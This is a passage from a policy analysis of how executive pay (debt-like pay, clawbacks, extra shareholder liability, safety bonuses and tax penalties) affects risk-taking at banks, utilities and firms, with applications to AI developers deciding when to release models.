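| 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1% of the shares and 2% of the debt | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

She prefers the risky project if she holds only shares. If she also holds 1% of the debt, she owns 1% of the firm's total value, so she gains nothing by gambling at the lenders' expense. She prefers the steady project if she holds 2% of the debt.

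Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that debt-like pay works better than a bonus that depends only on the firm staying solvent. A manager who is also a creditor has a reason to preserve what is left for creditors even when the firm is about to fail, while a bonus she is about to lose gives her none. They usually favour a mix weighted towards equity over equal shares of debt and equity, because equity usually gives managers a stronger reason to work hard. More debt makes sense when bankruptcy is likely or when the manager's effort could raise the amount creditors recover.

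Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015), in *Executive Compensation and Risk-Taking*, suggest tying part of a bank CEO's pay to the price of insuring the bank's debt. If investors thought the bank was becoming riskier, that price would rise and the CEO's pay would fall, long before any failure. Shareholders might not adopt such a contract themselves, because they benefit when insured depositors don't demand higher interest from a riskier bank.

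The price of insuring an AI developer's debt would be a much poorer measure of the danger its models pose. If a model injured thousands of people but the developer could still pay its lenders, that price might barely change.

### Pensions and deferred pay before the 2008 crisis

Many American executives already had debt-like pay, because their companies owed them pensions and deferred salary that a bankruptcy could wipe out. Companies first had to publish detailed figures on these debts in 2007. *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (Wei and Yermack, 2011) found that when a company revealed that it owed its chief executive a lot, its bonds rose in price, its shares fell, and both became less volatile. Bolton and colleagues found that the price of insuring a bank's debt fell after similar disclosures. Investors apparently expected these executives to be cautious, and thought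 lenders would benefit at shareholders' expense.

Studies of the crisis suggest that investors were right. In *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015), Bennett, Güntay and Unal found that banks had a lower risk of default and performed better if their chief executives had more debt-like pay relative to their equity in 2006. Van Bekkum's *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016) links debt-like pay to smaller swings in banks' share prices and smaller extreme losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, by contrast, found that chief executives' larger shareholdings gave banks no protection.

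But none of these studies assigned pensions at random. A chief executive with a large pension has usually spent decades at the same company and may be close to retirement, so he might be cautious whatever his pay.

Chason (2013), in *The Uneasy Case for Deferring Banker Pay*, doubts that regulators should require banks to defer pay. He treats deferred bonuses as a form of debt and argues that the threat of losing them is too remote to outweigh the reward for taking risks, particularly when governments often rescue banks. If an executive has $5 million of deferred pay, a gamble that raises the chance of failure by one percentage point costs her only $50,000 on average.

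He also warns that bankers might take more risk to make up for the low return on debt. That seems less convincing, since the studies of the crisis suggest the opposite. His worry about executives at a bank in trouble is more serious. The Dodd-Frank procedure for liquidating a large financial firm would wipe out their deferred pay, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for a bailout instead of cooperating with regulators.

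### Shares that can cost more than their value

Shares and deferred pay can't fall below zero, so they stop deterring an executive once she has lost everything the company owes her. To remove that limit, the lawyers Claire Hill and Richard Painter (2010), in *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests*, proposed making highly paid investment bankers personally liable for some of their bank's debts. One way to do this is through shares whose owners must pay in more money if the bank fails. Goodhart and Lastra (2020), in *Equity Finance*, proposed a separate class of shares for insiders, with greater liability than outsiders' shares.

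In the worked example of an early AI release, the executive owned shares worth 100 and expected to gain 8. Suppose the shares also obliged her to pay another 100 if the company collapsed. Her expected result would be

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 200 = -2,$$

so she would wait. She would now release only if the chance of disaster was below about 9%, compared with 16.7% before. Society in that example would want her to wait at anything above 1.8%.

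American banks once had shares like this. Before the 1930s, many states made the shareholders of a failed bank pay in extra money, often up to the face value of their shares. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared how about 4,200 similar-sized banks fared during the Great Depression in neighbouring states with different rules. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability ran into distress 29% more often.

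*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies personal liability among bank managers in New England from 1867 to 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Managers who married later ran banks that borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was rich. A banker's wedding date probably has little to do with his appetite for risk, so this is some of the best evidence that personal losses affect how bankers behave.

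These banks were small, and the people who ran them often had much of their wealth at stake. Extra liability would matter less to an executive who could pay the maximum and still be a billionaire.

### Britain's long deferral and its reversal

Britain introduced its Remuneration Code for bankers in 2010. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared banks with other British financial firms before and after the code. Both groups contributed more to risk across the financial system after 2010, but the increase was smaller at the banks. Bank chief executives also became more likely to leave without being forced out.

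The result on risk is what the regulators wanted, but new capital rules and closer supervision also pushed British banks towards caution in the same years. *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?*, Chicago Booth's summary of the 2016 draft, adds that pay contracts became more complex. It also reports that the affected shares rose 5% in the three days around the announcement of the stricter code and fell 2% when the EU bonus cap took effect. Investors seem to have thought the code would cost banks less than the cap.

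In the laboratory experiments by Harris and colleagues, malus had the same weaknesses as the bonus cap. It reduced risk-taking significantly less when volunteers had to hit a high target to earn a bonus and, in the follow-up experiment, when their bonuses depended on beating other people.

A badly designed clawback can encourage gambling, as Bank of England staff pointed out in a blog post, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England*. If poor results trigger the clawback and results are already worsening, a gamble may be an executive's only chance of keeping her past bonuses. Basing the trigger on how well she managed risk avoids much of this problem.

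When British banks have cut bonuses, the sums have often been small compared with the damage. In 2012 Lloyds took about £1.5 million from the deferred bonuses of 13 current and former executives over the mis-selling of loan insurance. By then the bank had set aside £3.2 billion for compensation, about 2,000 times as much.

In October 2025 the regulators cut the wait on senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) explains that the eight years consisted of seven years of deferral and a further 6 to 12 months in which bankers had to keep the shares they received. Other risk-takers had waited at least five years, according to DAC Beachcroft, and now also wait four. Senior bankers can receive part of a bonus from the first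 year instead of the third. WTW's *The Prudential Regulation Authority shake up and the quest for talent* (2025) notes that malus and clawback remain.

The regulators said the change would bring Britain closer to other countries. Nobody can yet say whether it has made banks riskier. A four-year deferral is long enough to catch some mistakes. In 2020 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank bought many of the bonds that ruined it, and it failed in March 2023. If it had paid a bonus in four equal yearly parts from early 2022, about half would still have been unpaid when it failed. But the Lloyds mis-selling went on for years before the bank had to pay for it.

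Banks may also apply the shorter wait to unpaid bonuses from earlier years, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*. So some bankers who made decisions expecting to wait seven years will get their money sooner. A long deferral deters risk-taking less if bankers expect a later government to shorten it.

### American clawbacks after corrected accounts

In the United States, general clawback rules apply to misstated accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers only chief executives and finance chiefs, and the SEC has used it sparingly. Since December 2023, the broader Rule 10D-1 has required companies listed on US stock exchanges to recover pay automatically from current and former executives when the company corrects a material error in its accounts, even if nobody did anything wrong. The company can't insure its executives against the loss.

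The executive gives back only the amount by which the error inflated her incentive pay. If she received a $3 million bonus but would have received $2 million under the correct figures, she owes $1 million, and the rule adds no penalty.

The rule covers pay that depends on financial results, including the share price. It doesn't cover shares or options that vest simply because time passes, which is a large exception for AI developers.

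There is still little evidence on the rule itself, because companies have been subject to it for only three years. But many firms had already adopted clawback policies voluntarily. Studies that Logue and colleagues review link these policies to better financial reporting, and a 2023 study by Babenko and others links them to lower risk. However, firms that choose a clawback may be more careful to begin with, so the policies may not have caused these differences.

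Managers also reached their targets in other ways. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that total manipulation did not fall after a company adopted a clawback. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but they did more to raise short-term profits by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research.

Boards rarely use clawback policies, but they can recover large sums under enough pressure. Wells Fargo's board did so in 2016 and 2017, after a public scandal over millions of accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. It cancelled or recovered about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay and about $67 million of former head of retail banking Carrie Tolstedt's. Most of this was equity that they had not yet received or exercised, so the bank could cancel it instead of recovering cash from them.

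### Sixteen years without a rule on bankers' pay

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also required six federal agencies to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Section 956 of the Act gave them nine months to write the rule.

The agencies' 2011 proposal would have made the largest institutions defer at least half of top executives' incentive pay for three years. A stricter proposal in 2016 would have raised this to 60% for four years and allowed clawback for seven years after that. In 2024 four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the law requires all six to act together, and the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join. The FDIC withdrew its support in March 2025.

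Logue and colleagues reported in March 2026 that no rule had taken effect, and none seems to have since. Large American banks defer bonuses, partly because supervisors encourage it, but section 956 has never required them to.

### Taking pay back from failed banks

Title II of Dodd-Frank lets the FDIC recover two years of pay from executives who were "substantially responsible" for a large financial firm's failure. Mitts explains that the FDIC presumes that the chair, chief executive, president and finance chief were responsible. They can defend themselves by proving that they acted with reasonable care, but not by proving that something else, such as fraud by an employee, caused the failure.

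Mitts thinks this would deter sensible risks as well as reckless ones. It might also drive talented managers to the biggest banks, which the government seems least likely to liquidate. He would exempt executives who show that they did not cause the failure. The dispute remains theoretical because the government has never used the procedure.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, regulators closed it under the older law for insured banks, so Title II did not apply. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no measure of risk. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold about $3.6 million of shares under a prearranged plan less than two weeks before the collapse. The RECOUP Act, a bill in Congress that did not become law, would have let the FDIC recover two years of bonuses and profits on share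 sales from executives of failed banks.

The FDIC can still sue executives of failed banks for gross negligence, and in January 2025 it sued 17 of Silicon Valley Bank's former executives and directors for billions of dollars. There is no public sign that any of them has repaid a salary or bonus.

Past cases suggest that insurers would pay most of any settlement. The FDIC has made nearly 1,000 settlements over failed banks since 2008, but Logue and colleagues argue that it mainly pursues people whose insurance will pay. In 2011 it settled a $900 million claim against three former executives of Washington Mutual for about $65 million. According to press reports, the three paid about $400,000 in cash between them, though they also gave up claims to bonuses and retirement pay. Settlements paid mostly by insurers help refill the deposit insurance fund but do little to deter other executives.

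Credit Suisse was rescued in the same month, and Switzerland acted faster. In May 2023 its finance ministry ordered the bank to cancel all unpaid bonuses for the executive board and to cut those of the next two levels of management by 50% and 25%. About 1,000 people lost a total of 50 to 60 million francs. In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the cuts unlawful after a group of former managers complained, though the government could appeal.

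Credit Suisse had also paid some of its staff in debt-like awards that would lose their value if the bank's riskiest bonds did. When the Swiss regulator wrote off 16 billion francs of those bonds, staff lost awards that press reports valued at about $400 million, several times the amount the finance ministry had cut. In October 2025 the same court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for writing off the bonds, and the regulator said it would appeal.

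Staff had accepted the debt-like awards in their contracts years earlier, while the finance ministry imposed its cuts after the rescue. But the awards did not stop years of scandals and losses. We can't tell whether Credit Suisse would have taken even more risk without them, but some debt-like pay isn't enough to keep a bank safe.

### A fine of five years' pay

Logue and colleagues propose a civil penalty for executives whose negligence substantially raised the risk that their bank would collapse. The penalty would normally be five years of total pay, including shares and benefits, and three times that for gross negligence or crime. It would apply if the bank failed or needed a bank-specific rescue, and it would cover former executives. Executives could not use insurance to pay it. Logue and colleagues prefer this to compulsory equity pay partly because only 622 of the country's 4,348 insured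 banks are publicly traded.

The earlier example of an executive who earns $10 million a year shows how much the size of the penalty matters. A gamble would add $1 million to her pay but raise the chance of collapse by one percentage point.

| Penalty | Amount | Average cost of the gamble to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years' pay, as in Dodd-Frank | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Five years' pay | $50 million | $500,000 |
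| Fifteen years' pay, for gross negligence | $150 million | $1.5 million |

Only the largest penalty outweighs the $1 million, and only if she is fairly sure that the government would impose it. If she has an even chance of escaping it, her average cost falls to $750,000 and she gambles. Because regulators have often failed to use such powers, Logue and colleagues want a collapse to start the process automatically. They also suggest that Congress could let private citizens sue.

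The proposal avoids part of Mitts's objection because a careful executive would owe nothing. But an executive who made a mistake could still have to pay for a failure that would have happened anyway. Logue and colleagues accept this because it is nearly impossible to prove that one decision caused a bank run.

Courts would also have to decide in hindsight what a reasonable banker would have done. Logue and colleagues think courts could compare the executive with others at thousands of banks, and look for well-known failures such as dropping protection against rising interest rates while holding long-term bonds. A court judging an executive at an AI developer would have only a handful of companies for comparison, and there would be much less agreement about what a careful executive would do.

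## What happens when executives' pay is tied to safety?

After a disaster, it is hard to prove that an executive was careless. Safety-linked pay avoids that problem because it depends on things the company can measure every year, such as the number of injuries or inspections.

The results have been discouraging. Transocean's executives received safety bonuses for the year in which one of its oil rigs exploded and killed 11 people. A California power company scored well above its targets in a year when its equipment probably started a fire that killed 19. Its board then cut some bonuses, but the chief executive's total pay still rose. Few studies have tested whether linking pay to safety prevents accidents. It can also lead people to leave accidents unreported.

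### Paying for what a company can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for one task makes people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention between tasks. For example, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

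Here is an example with invented numbers. A safety manager can check known hazards, which her company can count, or look for hazards that nobody has thought of, which it can't. Suppose the safety she produces is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. On a fixed salary she works 40 hours and splits them evenly, because she likes both tasks equally:

$$20 \times 20 = 400.$$

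If the company pays her for each check, she works 50 hours and spends them all on checks:

$$50 \times 0 = 0.$$

She works harder, but the company is less safe. The example is extreme because it assumes that each task is useless without the other. If the tasks' benefits added up instead, the bonus would raise the total from 40 to 50.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for tying pay to other tasks that take time away from it.

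They also describe two ways around the problem. An employer can encourage a task it can't measure by weakening the rewards for competing tasks, or it can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI developer that couldn't measure its models' safety could still reduce what managers gain from an early release, or pay its safety staff in a way that doesn't depend on releases.

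### Transocean's best year for safety

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later the company told shareholders that, despite the loss of life, it had achieved the "best year in safety performance" in its history. Its top executives received about two-thirds of their maximum safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money, roughly $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

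The claim rested largely on the injury rate, which counts injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Suppose a company has 18,000 workers, about as many as Transocean had, and each works 2,000 hours a year. That makes 180 blocks of 200,000 hours, so 11 deaths raise the rate by

$$11 / 180 \approx 0.06.$$

Eleven fewer minor injuries elsewhere would offset this. The measure also excludes the oil spill, which mostly harmed people who didn't work for Transocean.

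Preventing falls and cuts takes different work from preventing explosions, so a company can be good at one and bad at the other. An independent panel warned the oil industry about this in 2007, after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. It found that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for a sign that its refineries were preventing major accidents well enough.

Transocean's board could have overruled the formula. It had withheld executives' bonuses for 2009 after four deaths.

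### California's approved pay plans

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, tied executives' pay to safety before its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and was the deadliest fire in the state's history. NBC News found that PG&E's top five executives received roughly $17 million in bonuses from 2012 to 2017, partly for beating safety benchmarks. Regulators blamed the fire on years of poor maintenance.

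In 2019 California passed AB 1054, which offers private electric utilities a yearly safety certificate. To get one, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a board committee with safety experience and an executive pay structure approved by the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety.

The law, which FindLaw reproduces, requires pay structures to make safety a priority and use measurable, enforceable targets. It also requires a significant part of pay to depend on the utility's long-term performance and value. The utility can pay this part in its own shares, which executives must wait at least three years to receive or sell. The law allows, but doesn't require, a utility to tie all incentive pay to safety and to cancel all of it after causing a catastrophic fire that kills someone.

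Approval usually involves some negotiation. In 2023 PG&E submitted its plan in March and revised it twice by late April. Energy Safety issued a draft decision in August and approved the plan in September. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* page lists one denial since 2020, for Bear Valley, a small utility that won approval four months later with a revised plan. TURN (2021), a group that represents utility customers, argued that the 2021 plans did not meet the law's requirements and that the state should reject them and write proper standards first. The state adopted guidelines about a year later. Energy Safety does not set or approve how much executives earn.

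The certificate is valuable to a utility whose equipment starts a fire. When the utility asks the state's Public Utilities Commission to let it recover the costs, the commission presumes it acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. The law also caps what most certificate holders must repay the state's wildfire fund if the commission finds them at fault. Energy Safety points out that the certificate does not shield a utility from liability.

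Utilities therefore have a strong reason to get a pay plan approved. But the benefit depends on holding the certificate, and it is no larger if the plan works well.

### Bonuses after the Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire began near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and burned for almost four weeks. Edison International, which owns the utility Southern California Edison, says it is likely that the utility's equipment could have been associated with the start of the fire. Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows how the company scored its performance that year on the goals behind the bonus of its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro. These are some of those goals.

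| Goal | Target | Result | Points for meeting the target | Points awarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of serious injuries among employees | 0.030 | 0.022 | 5 | 8 |
| Fires started in high-risk areas | 37 | 29 | 6 | 12 |
| Miles of insulated wire installed | 650 | 690 | 6 | 8 |
| Observations of staff in dangerous jobs | 32,000 | 43,292 | 2 | 4 |
| Core earnings | $2.37 billion | $2.52 billion | 40 | 54 |

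Edison International's goals were worth 100 points in total at target, and the company scored 140. Half of the 100 points were for safety and resilience, but only 11 depended on how many employees suffered serious injuries or how many fires started. Most of the other safety and resilience points rewarded work such as clearing vegetation and inspecting lines. Rewarding this work has an advantage, because a company can count inspections every year, while a catastrophic fire may not happen for a decade. But a company can complete every planned inspection and still miss the fault that starts a fire.

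A small grass fire and a fire that destroys a town each add one to the fire count. Each point was worth about $19,000 to Pizarro. If the score rises in a straight line between the target and the maximum, as several of the other scores seem to, one extra fire would have lowered the score by 0.75 points and his pay by about $14,000.

The plan also let the board cut or cancel bonuses if an employee died or a system failure seriously injured members of the public. Edison International recorded no such events for 2025. Investigators had not finished examining the fire, and a company facing hundreds of lawsuits has good reason not to record it as its own failure.

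The board then used its general discretion to cut the bonuses of Pizarro and two other executives by about 40%. Pizarro received $1.6 million instead of $2.7 million. He told Insurance Journal (2026) that he fully agreed with the cut, which he said did not reflect on the performance of the company or its executives. It was the second time the board had cut pay because of a wildfire, according to Pasadena Now. Some executives had lost their whole bonus after the Woolsey Fire of 2018.

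Pizarro's total pay still rose by 20% to $16.6 million, according to a Los Angeles Times article republished by ArcaMax. For every $100 of salary, his target was $135 in annual bonus and $680 in long-term awards. Half the bonus depended on safety and resilience goals, so those goals governed about 7% of his target pay:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 135}{100 + 135 + 680} \approx 0.07.$$

The long-term awards depend on earnings and the share price. Edison International argues that the awards still encourage safety, because a major fire lowers the share price. The awards that Pizarro and three colleagues held when the fire started lost nearly 40% of their value over the following 13 months, a much larger penalty than a reduced bonus.

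But shareholders don't bear the full cost of a fire. E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs* reports that the utility is drawing on the state's wildfire fund to pay claims. The state recently arranged another $18 billion for the fund.

The board also made sure that the fall in the share price would not count against new awards. One type of award depends on how the company's share returns compare with those of other utilities over three years. The period for the 2025 awards would normally have started on 1 January, but the board moved the start to 1 March, after the shares had dropped.

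It had a reasonable argument for this. The fall had made each unit of the award look nearly worthless, so under the old dates Pizarro would have received about 200,000 units instead of 33,829 to reach the same total value. He would have had about a 90% chance of getting nothing and a small chance of a very large payout, and odds like these can encourage executives to gamble.

### Has the California law reduced fires?

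Southern California Edison has given safety more weight in bonuses over time. Safety and resilience goals made up 10% of the target score in 2018, 55% from 2022 to 2025 and 60% in 2026. The board also cut senior executives' scores for safety failures every year from 2019 to 2024, by between 5 and 25 points, according to the company's *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2026). In 2020, when three contractors died, the board deducted 13 points.

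Good results in other areas can outweigh these deductions. In 2024 the utility's equipment started 178 fires, up from 90 the year before, and five contractors died. The board deducted 18 points, but four of the top five executives received larger cash bonuses than in 2023, as Peterson reported in the Los Angeles Times.

In December 2025 Jessica Block, chair of the state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, reviewed the number of fires started by the three big utilities and said it "didn't look like a whole lot of progress was being made", according to the Los Angeles Times. This is weak evidence against the pay rules, because the number of fires depends heavily on the weather and nobody knows how many there would have been without the law. But it doesn't support the claim that the rules work. The same month, Energy Safety (2025) approved the pay structures of Edison's utility and three others.

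California's law allows a stronger link between pay and safety. PG&E told the state in 2021 that it had redesigned both its annual bonuses and its long-term awards to depend largely on measurable reductions in risk. If utilities' results could be compared fairly, comparing PG&E with Edison would help test whether safety goals work better when more money depends on them.

### Britain's ban on water company bonuses

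Britain took a simpler approach with its Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, which followed years of public anger about sewage in rivers. The Act required Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, to ban performance pay for senior executives at companies that fail standards covering pollution, customers, financial strength and criminal convictions. A single pollution incident in the most serious category triggers the ban for that year.

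Unlike California's points system, the ban does not let good results elsewhere make up for a serious failure. In June 2025 the government announced that six companies could not pay bonuses to their chief executives and finance chiefs: Thames Water, Yorkshire Water, Anglian Water, Wessex Water, United Utilities and Southern Water.

The ban covers performance pay only, so executives could still receive more money in other forms.

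- Yorkshire Water's chief executive, Nicola Shaw, received about £1.3 million over two years from the company's offshore parent, as The Guardian revealed in August 2025. The company said the money was for work she did for the parent. The payments began before the ban, so they were not a response to it, but the ban did not stop them.
- Southern Water's chief executive received about £1.4 million for 2024–25, according to press reports, nearly double the year before.
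- Thames Water paid 21 managers about £2.5 million in April 2025 for staying with the company. It suspended further payments after a public outcry.

The bonus ban has probably had little chance to affect pollution so far. It first applied to the financial year that ended in March 2025, more than two months before the rules took effect, although executives could have expected it once the bill reached Parliament in September 2024. Water companies in England caused 75 serious pollution incidents in 2024, up from 47 in 2023. Later figures will be a better test, but the government is also raising fines and changing how it regulates the industry, so the ban's effect will be hard to isolate.

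In theory, an all-or-nothing ban also gives executives no further reason to prevent a second serious incident in the same year, because they have already lost that year's bonus.

### Boeing and Microsoft

Boeing and Microsoft changed their pay plans voluntarily in 2024, after public failures.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in mid-flight. Before then, Boeing had based 75% of its annual bonuses on financial results and 25% on operational goals, including safety and quality. In March the company told staff in its commercial aircraft division that 60% of their bonuses would now depend on safety and quality. In its defence and services divisions, 75% would still depend on financial results, but the rest would depend only on safety and quality.

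The change covered thousands of people who design and build aircraft, which may matter more than the chief executive's bonus. But the top executives earn most of their pay from shares. Dave Calhoun, the chief executive at the time, turned down a bonus of about $2.8 million for 2023, yet his total pay that year rose about 45%, to $32.8 million.

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in cybersecurity. The change followed a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials. A government review board blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. From July 2024, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of each leader's bonus.

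Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year that ended in June 2024. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, and reached about $96.5 million the following year, mostly because of share awards.

Cutting a bonus by half signals to staff what the company values, which may help. But it is a weak financial incentive, because a chief executive who expects $79 million in a bad year for security has little reason to fear losing $5.5 million.

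### The US Justice Department's pilot

In March 2023 the US Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot to tie pay to good behaviour at companies that settle criminal cases. Each company had to include compliance with the law among its criteria for bonuses. A company that recovered pay from wrongdoers could subtract the amount from its fine.

If a company recovers $1 million from a manager who paid bribes, it keeps the money and its fine falls by $1 million, leaving it $2 million ahead before legal costs. If it tries in good faith and fails, prosecutors can still reduce the fine by up to 25% of the amount it sought. These reductions address one of the main reasons boards rarely use clawbacks, which is that suing a former colleague may cost more than it brings in.

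The known penalty reductions were small. The chemical company Albemarle settled a bribery case in September 2023 and received a reduction of $763,453 for bonuses it had withheld, compared with a penalty of about $98 million. The software company SAP received a reduction of $109,141 in January 2024. Neither reduction was for recovering money already paid.

The pilot's three-year term ended in March 2026, and there is no clear public sign that the department renewed it. The pilot seems too small to show whether such a policy prevents crime. It also applied only to companies that prosecutors had already caught, though the prospect of a lower fine may have led others to adopt clawback policies in advance.

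### Fewer accidents, or fewer reports?

An executive whose bonus depends on the injury rate can earn it by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them. Southern California Edison is a well-documented example of the second. California used to reward the utility itself for low injury rates. In 2004 the company admitted that it had underreported injuries for seven years and offered to return or give up $35 million, according to ISHN's *SoCal Edison admits award-winning safety data was flawed*. The company said most of the missing cases were minor, such as requests for bandages, and many omissions were inadvertent, but managers had also kept some information out of the reports. ISHN reports that a lawyer on the regulator's staff called the scheme an incentive to underreport.

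The utility now has auditors check a sample of the figures behind its bonuses. They can confirm that a reported injury is in the right category, but they have a harder time finding an injury that a worker never mentioned.

Pransky and colleagues (1999) also found underreporting at three industrial sites where managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers surveyed had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said they had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. Some feared reprisals, and managers had made reporting harder. The study did not compare these sites with others that had no such goal, so it can't show how much of the underreporting the goal caused.

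In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the evidence on safety rewards for workers. It found little research on whether they affect injury reporting, although several experts thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage it.

Some evidence on pollution is more encouraging. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied large US companies that added social and environmental goals to executives' pay, and found that their emissions later fell. But companies that adopt such goals may already be planning to pollute less.

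No study appears to have settled whether safety-linked pay for executives prevents serious accidents. The best test would count deaths, which are much harder to hide than sprains. But most companies have so few deaths that a change from one year to the next is usually due to chance, and disasters on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon are even rarer.

### What AI goals in pay plans reward

Some companies now pay executives partly for what they do with AI. Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on pay, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements that US-listed companies filed in 2026. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 companies, or about 2%, included AI in executives' incentives. Of those, 12% had a separate AI measure, 60% made AI part of a broader goal such as modernising the business, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

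Most of these companies reward executives for adopting AI, building the company's ability to use it or changing how people work. One industrial company replaced a social and environmental goal with a measure of AI use worth about 5% of the annual bonus. Haggerty warns that goals like this may reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody really uses.

A few plans mention risk. One company judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks, and a financial firm's goals include AI governance as well as adoption and deployment. But these are goals for companies that use AI, so they mainly concern how staff use the tools. They would do little to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

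No listed AI developer appears to tie its executives' pay to the safety of its models. Neither Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at Anthropic nor Elon Musk's award at SpaceX depends on model safety. Alphabet links part of its top executives' equity to how its shares perform against those of other large companies.

Microsoft, which also trains its own models, comes closest to tying executives' pay to model safety through its cybersecurity goals. These goals give leaders a reason to protect its systems and customers from hackers, but a model could be well protected against theft and still help its users attack someone else. To go further, an AI developer would first need a measure of model safety that its own staff couldn't easily game.

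## Do firms work around pay limits, and do limits change pay elsewhere?

Companies often respond to a pay limit by paying people in ways the limit doesn't cover. European banks replaced bonuses with role-based allowances, and the chief executive of a British water company received money from its offshore parent. The longest record of this comes from American tax law, which has penalised certain kinds of executive pay since 1984. Companies often accepted the tax cost or switched to forms of pay that Congress had exempted, and some treated the legal maximum as a normal amount to pay.

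Employers also compete for the same people, so a rule for one company can affect pay at others. That matters for AI developers because their researchers can change jobs easily, and some have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The 1984 penalty on golden parachutes

A golden parachute is a payment an executive receives if she loses or leaves her job after a takeover. When another company bought the manufacturer Bendix in 1982, Bendix paid its chief executive, William Agee, a golden parachute worth $4.1 million. Murphy's testimony to Congress, *Compensation Structure and Systemic Risk* (2009), describes how public anger over the payment led to a tax penalty.

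The penalty applies once the payments reach three times the executive's "base amount", which is her average taxable pay over the previous five years. She then owes an extra 20% tax on everything above the base amount, and the company can't deduct that excess from its taxable profits. The Independent Institute, a think tank, describes both parts of the penalty in a report on the takeover laws of the period.

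Suppose an executive's base amount is $1 million. She owes no penalty if she receives $2.99 million, but if she receives $3 million, she owes a 20% tax on the $2 million above her base amount, or $400,000. Many companies promised to cover this tax with a further payment called a gross-up. *Golden Parachute Tax Provisions Fall Flat* (Hankinson, 2005) argued that gross-ups had softened the law's effect on executives.

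Gross-ups are expensive because the 20% tax applies to them too, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling explains. If income tax takes another 40%, the executive keeps only 40 cents of each extra dollar. To cover her $400,000, the company has to pay

$$\frac{400{,}000}{1 - 0.4 - 0.2} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

At today's 21% corporate tax rate, the company also loses deductions worth $630,000. The last $10,000 of severance therefore costs shareholders about $1.6 million, while the executive pays nothing extra.

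Murphy reports that hundreds of companies without golden parachutes introduced them after the law passed. Boards could now see how much they could promise without a penalty, and many contracts came to offer just under three times the base amount. The law covered only payments linked to a change of control, so companies could avoid it by promising severance to executives they dismissed for other reasons as well, which could cost shareholders even more.

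Murphy concludes that the law increased the payments it was meant to reduce. That is plausible, but some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Takeovers were booming in the 1980s, and by the start of 1984 about 48% of America's thousand largest companies already protected their top officers with employment contracts.

Gross-ups eventually became rare. Shearman & Sterling calls them "all but obsolete" at the hundred large companies it surveys, and credits pressure from big investors and "say-on-pay", the advisory votes on executive pay that listed US companies have had to hold since 2011. Shareholders had good reason to object, because gross-ups made them pay the executives' tax. They would have much less reason to object to a workaround that helped an AI developer release a profitable model sooner.

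### The million-dollar limit

During the 1992 presidential campaign, Bill Clinton promised to stop companies from deducting pay above $1 million. Companies began responding before any law passed. Murphy describes companies urging staff to exercise stock options before the end of the year, and investment banks paying their 1992 bonuses early. Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns said they were considering becoming private partnerships again.

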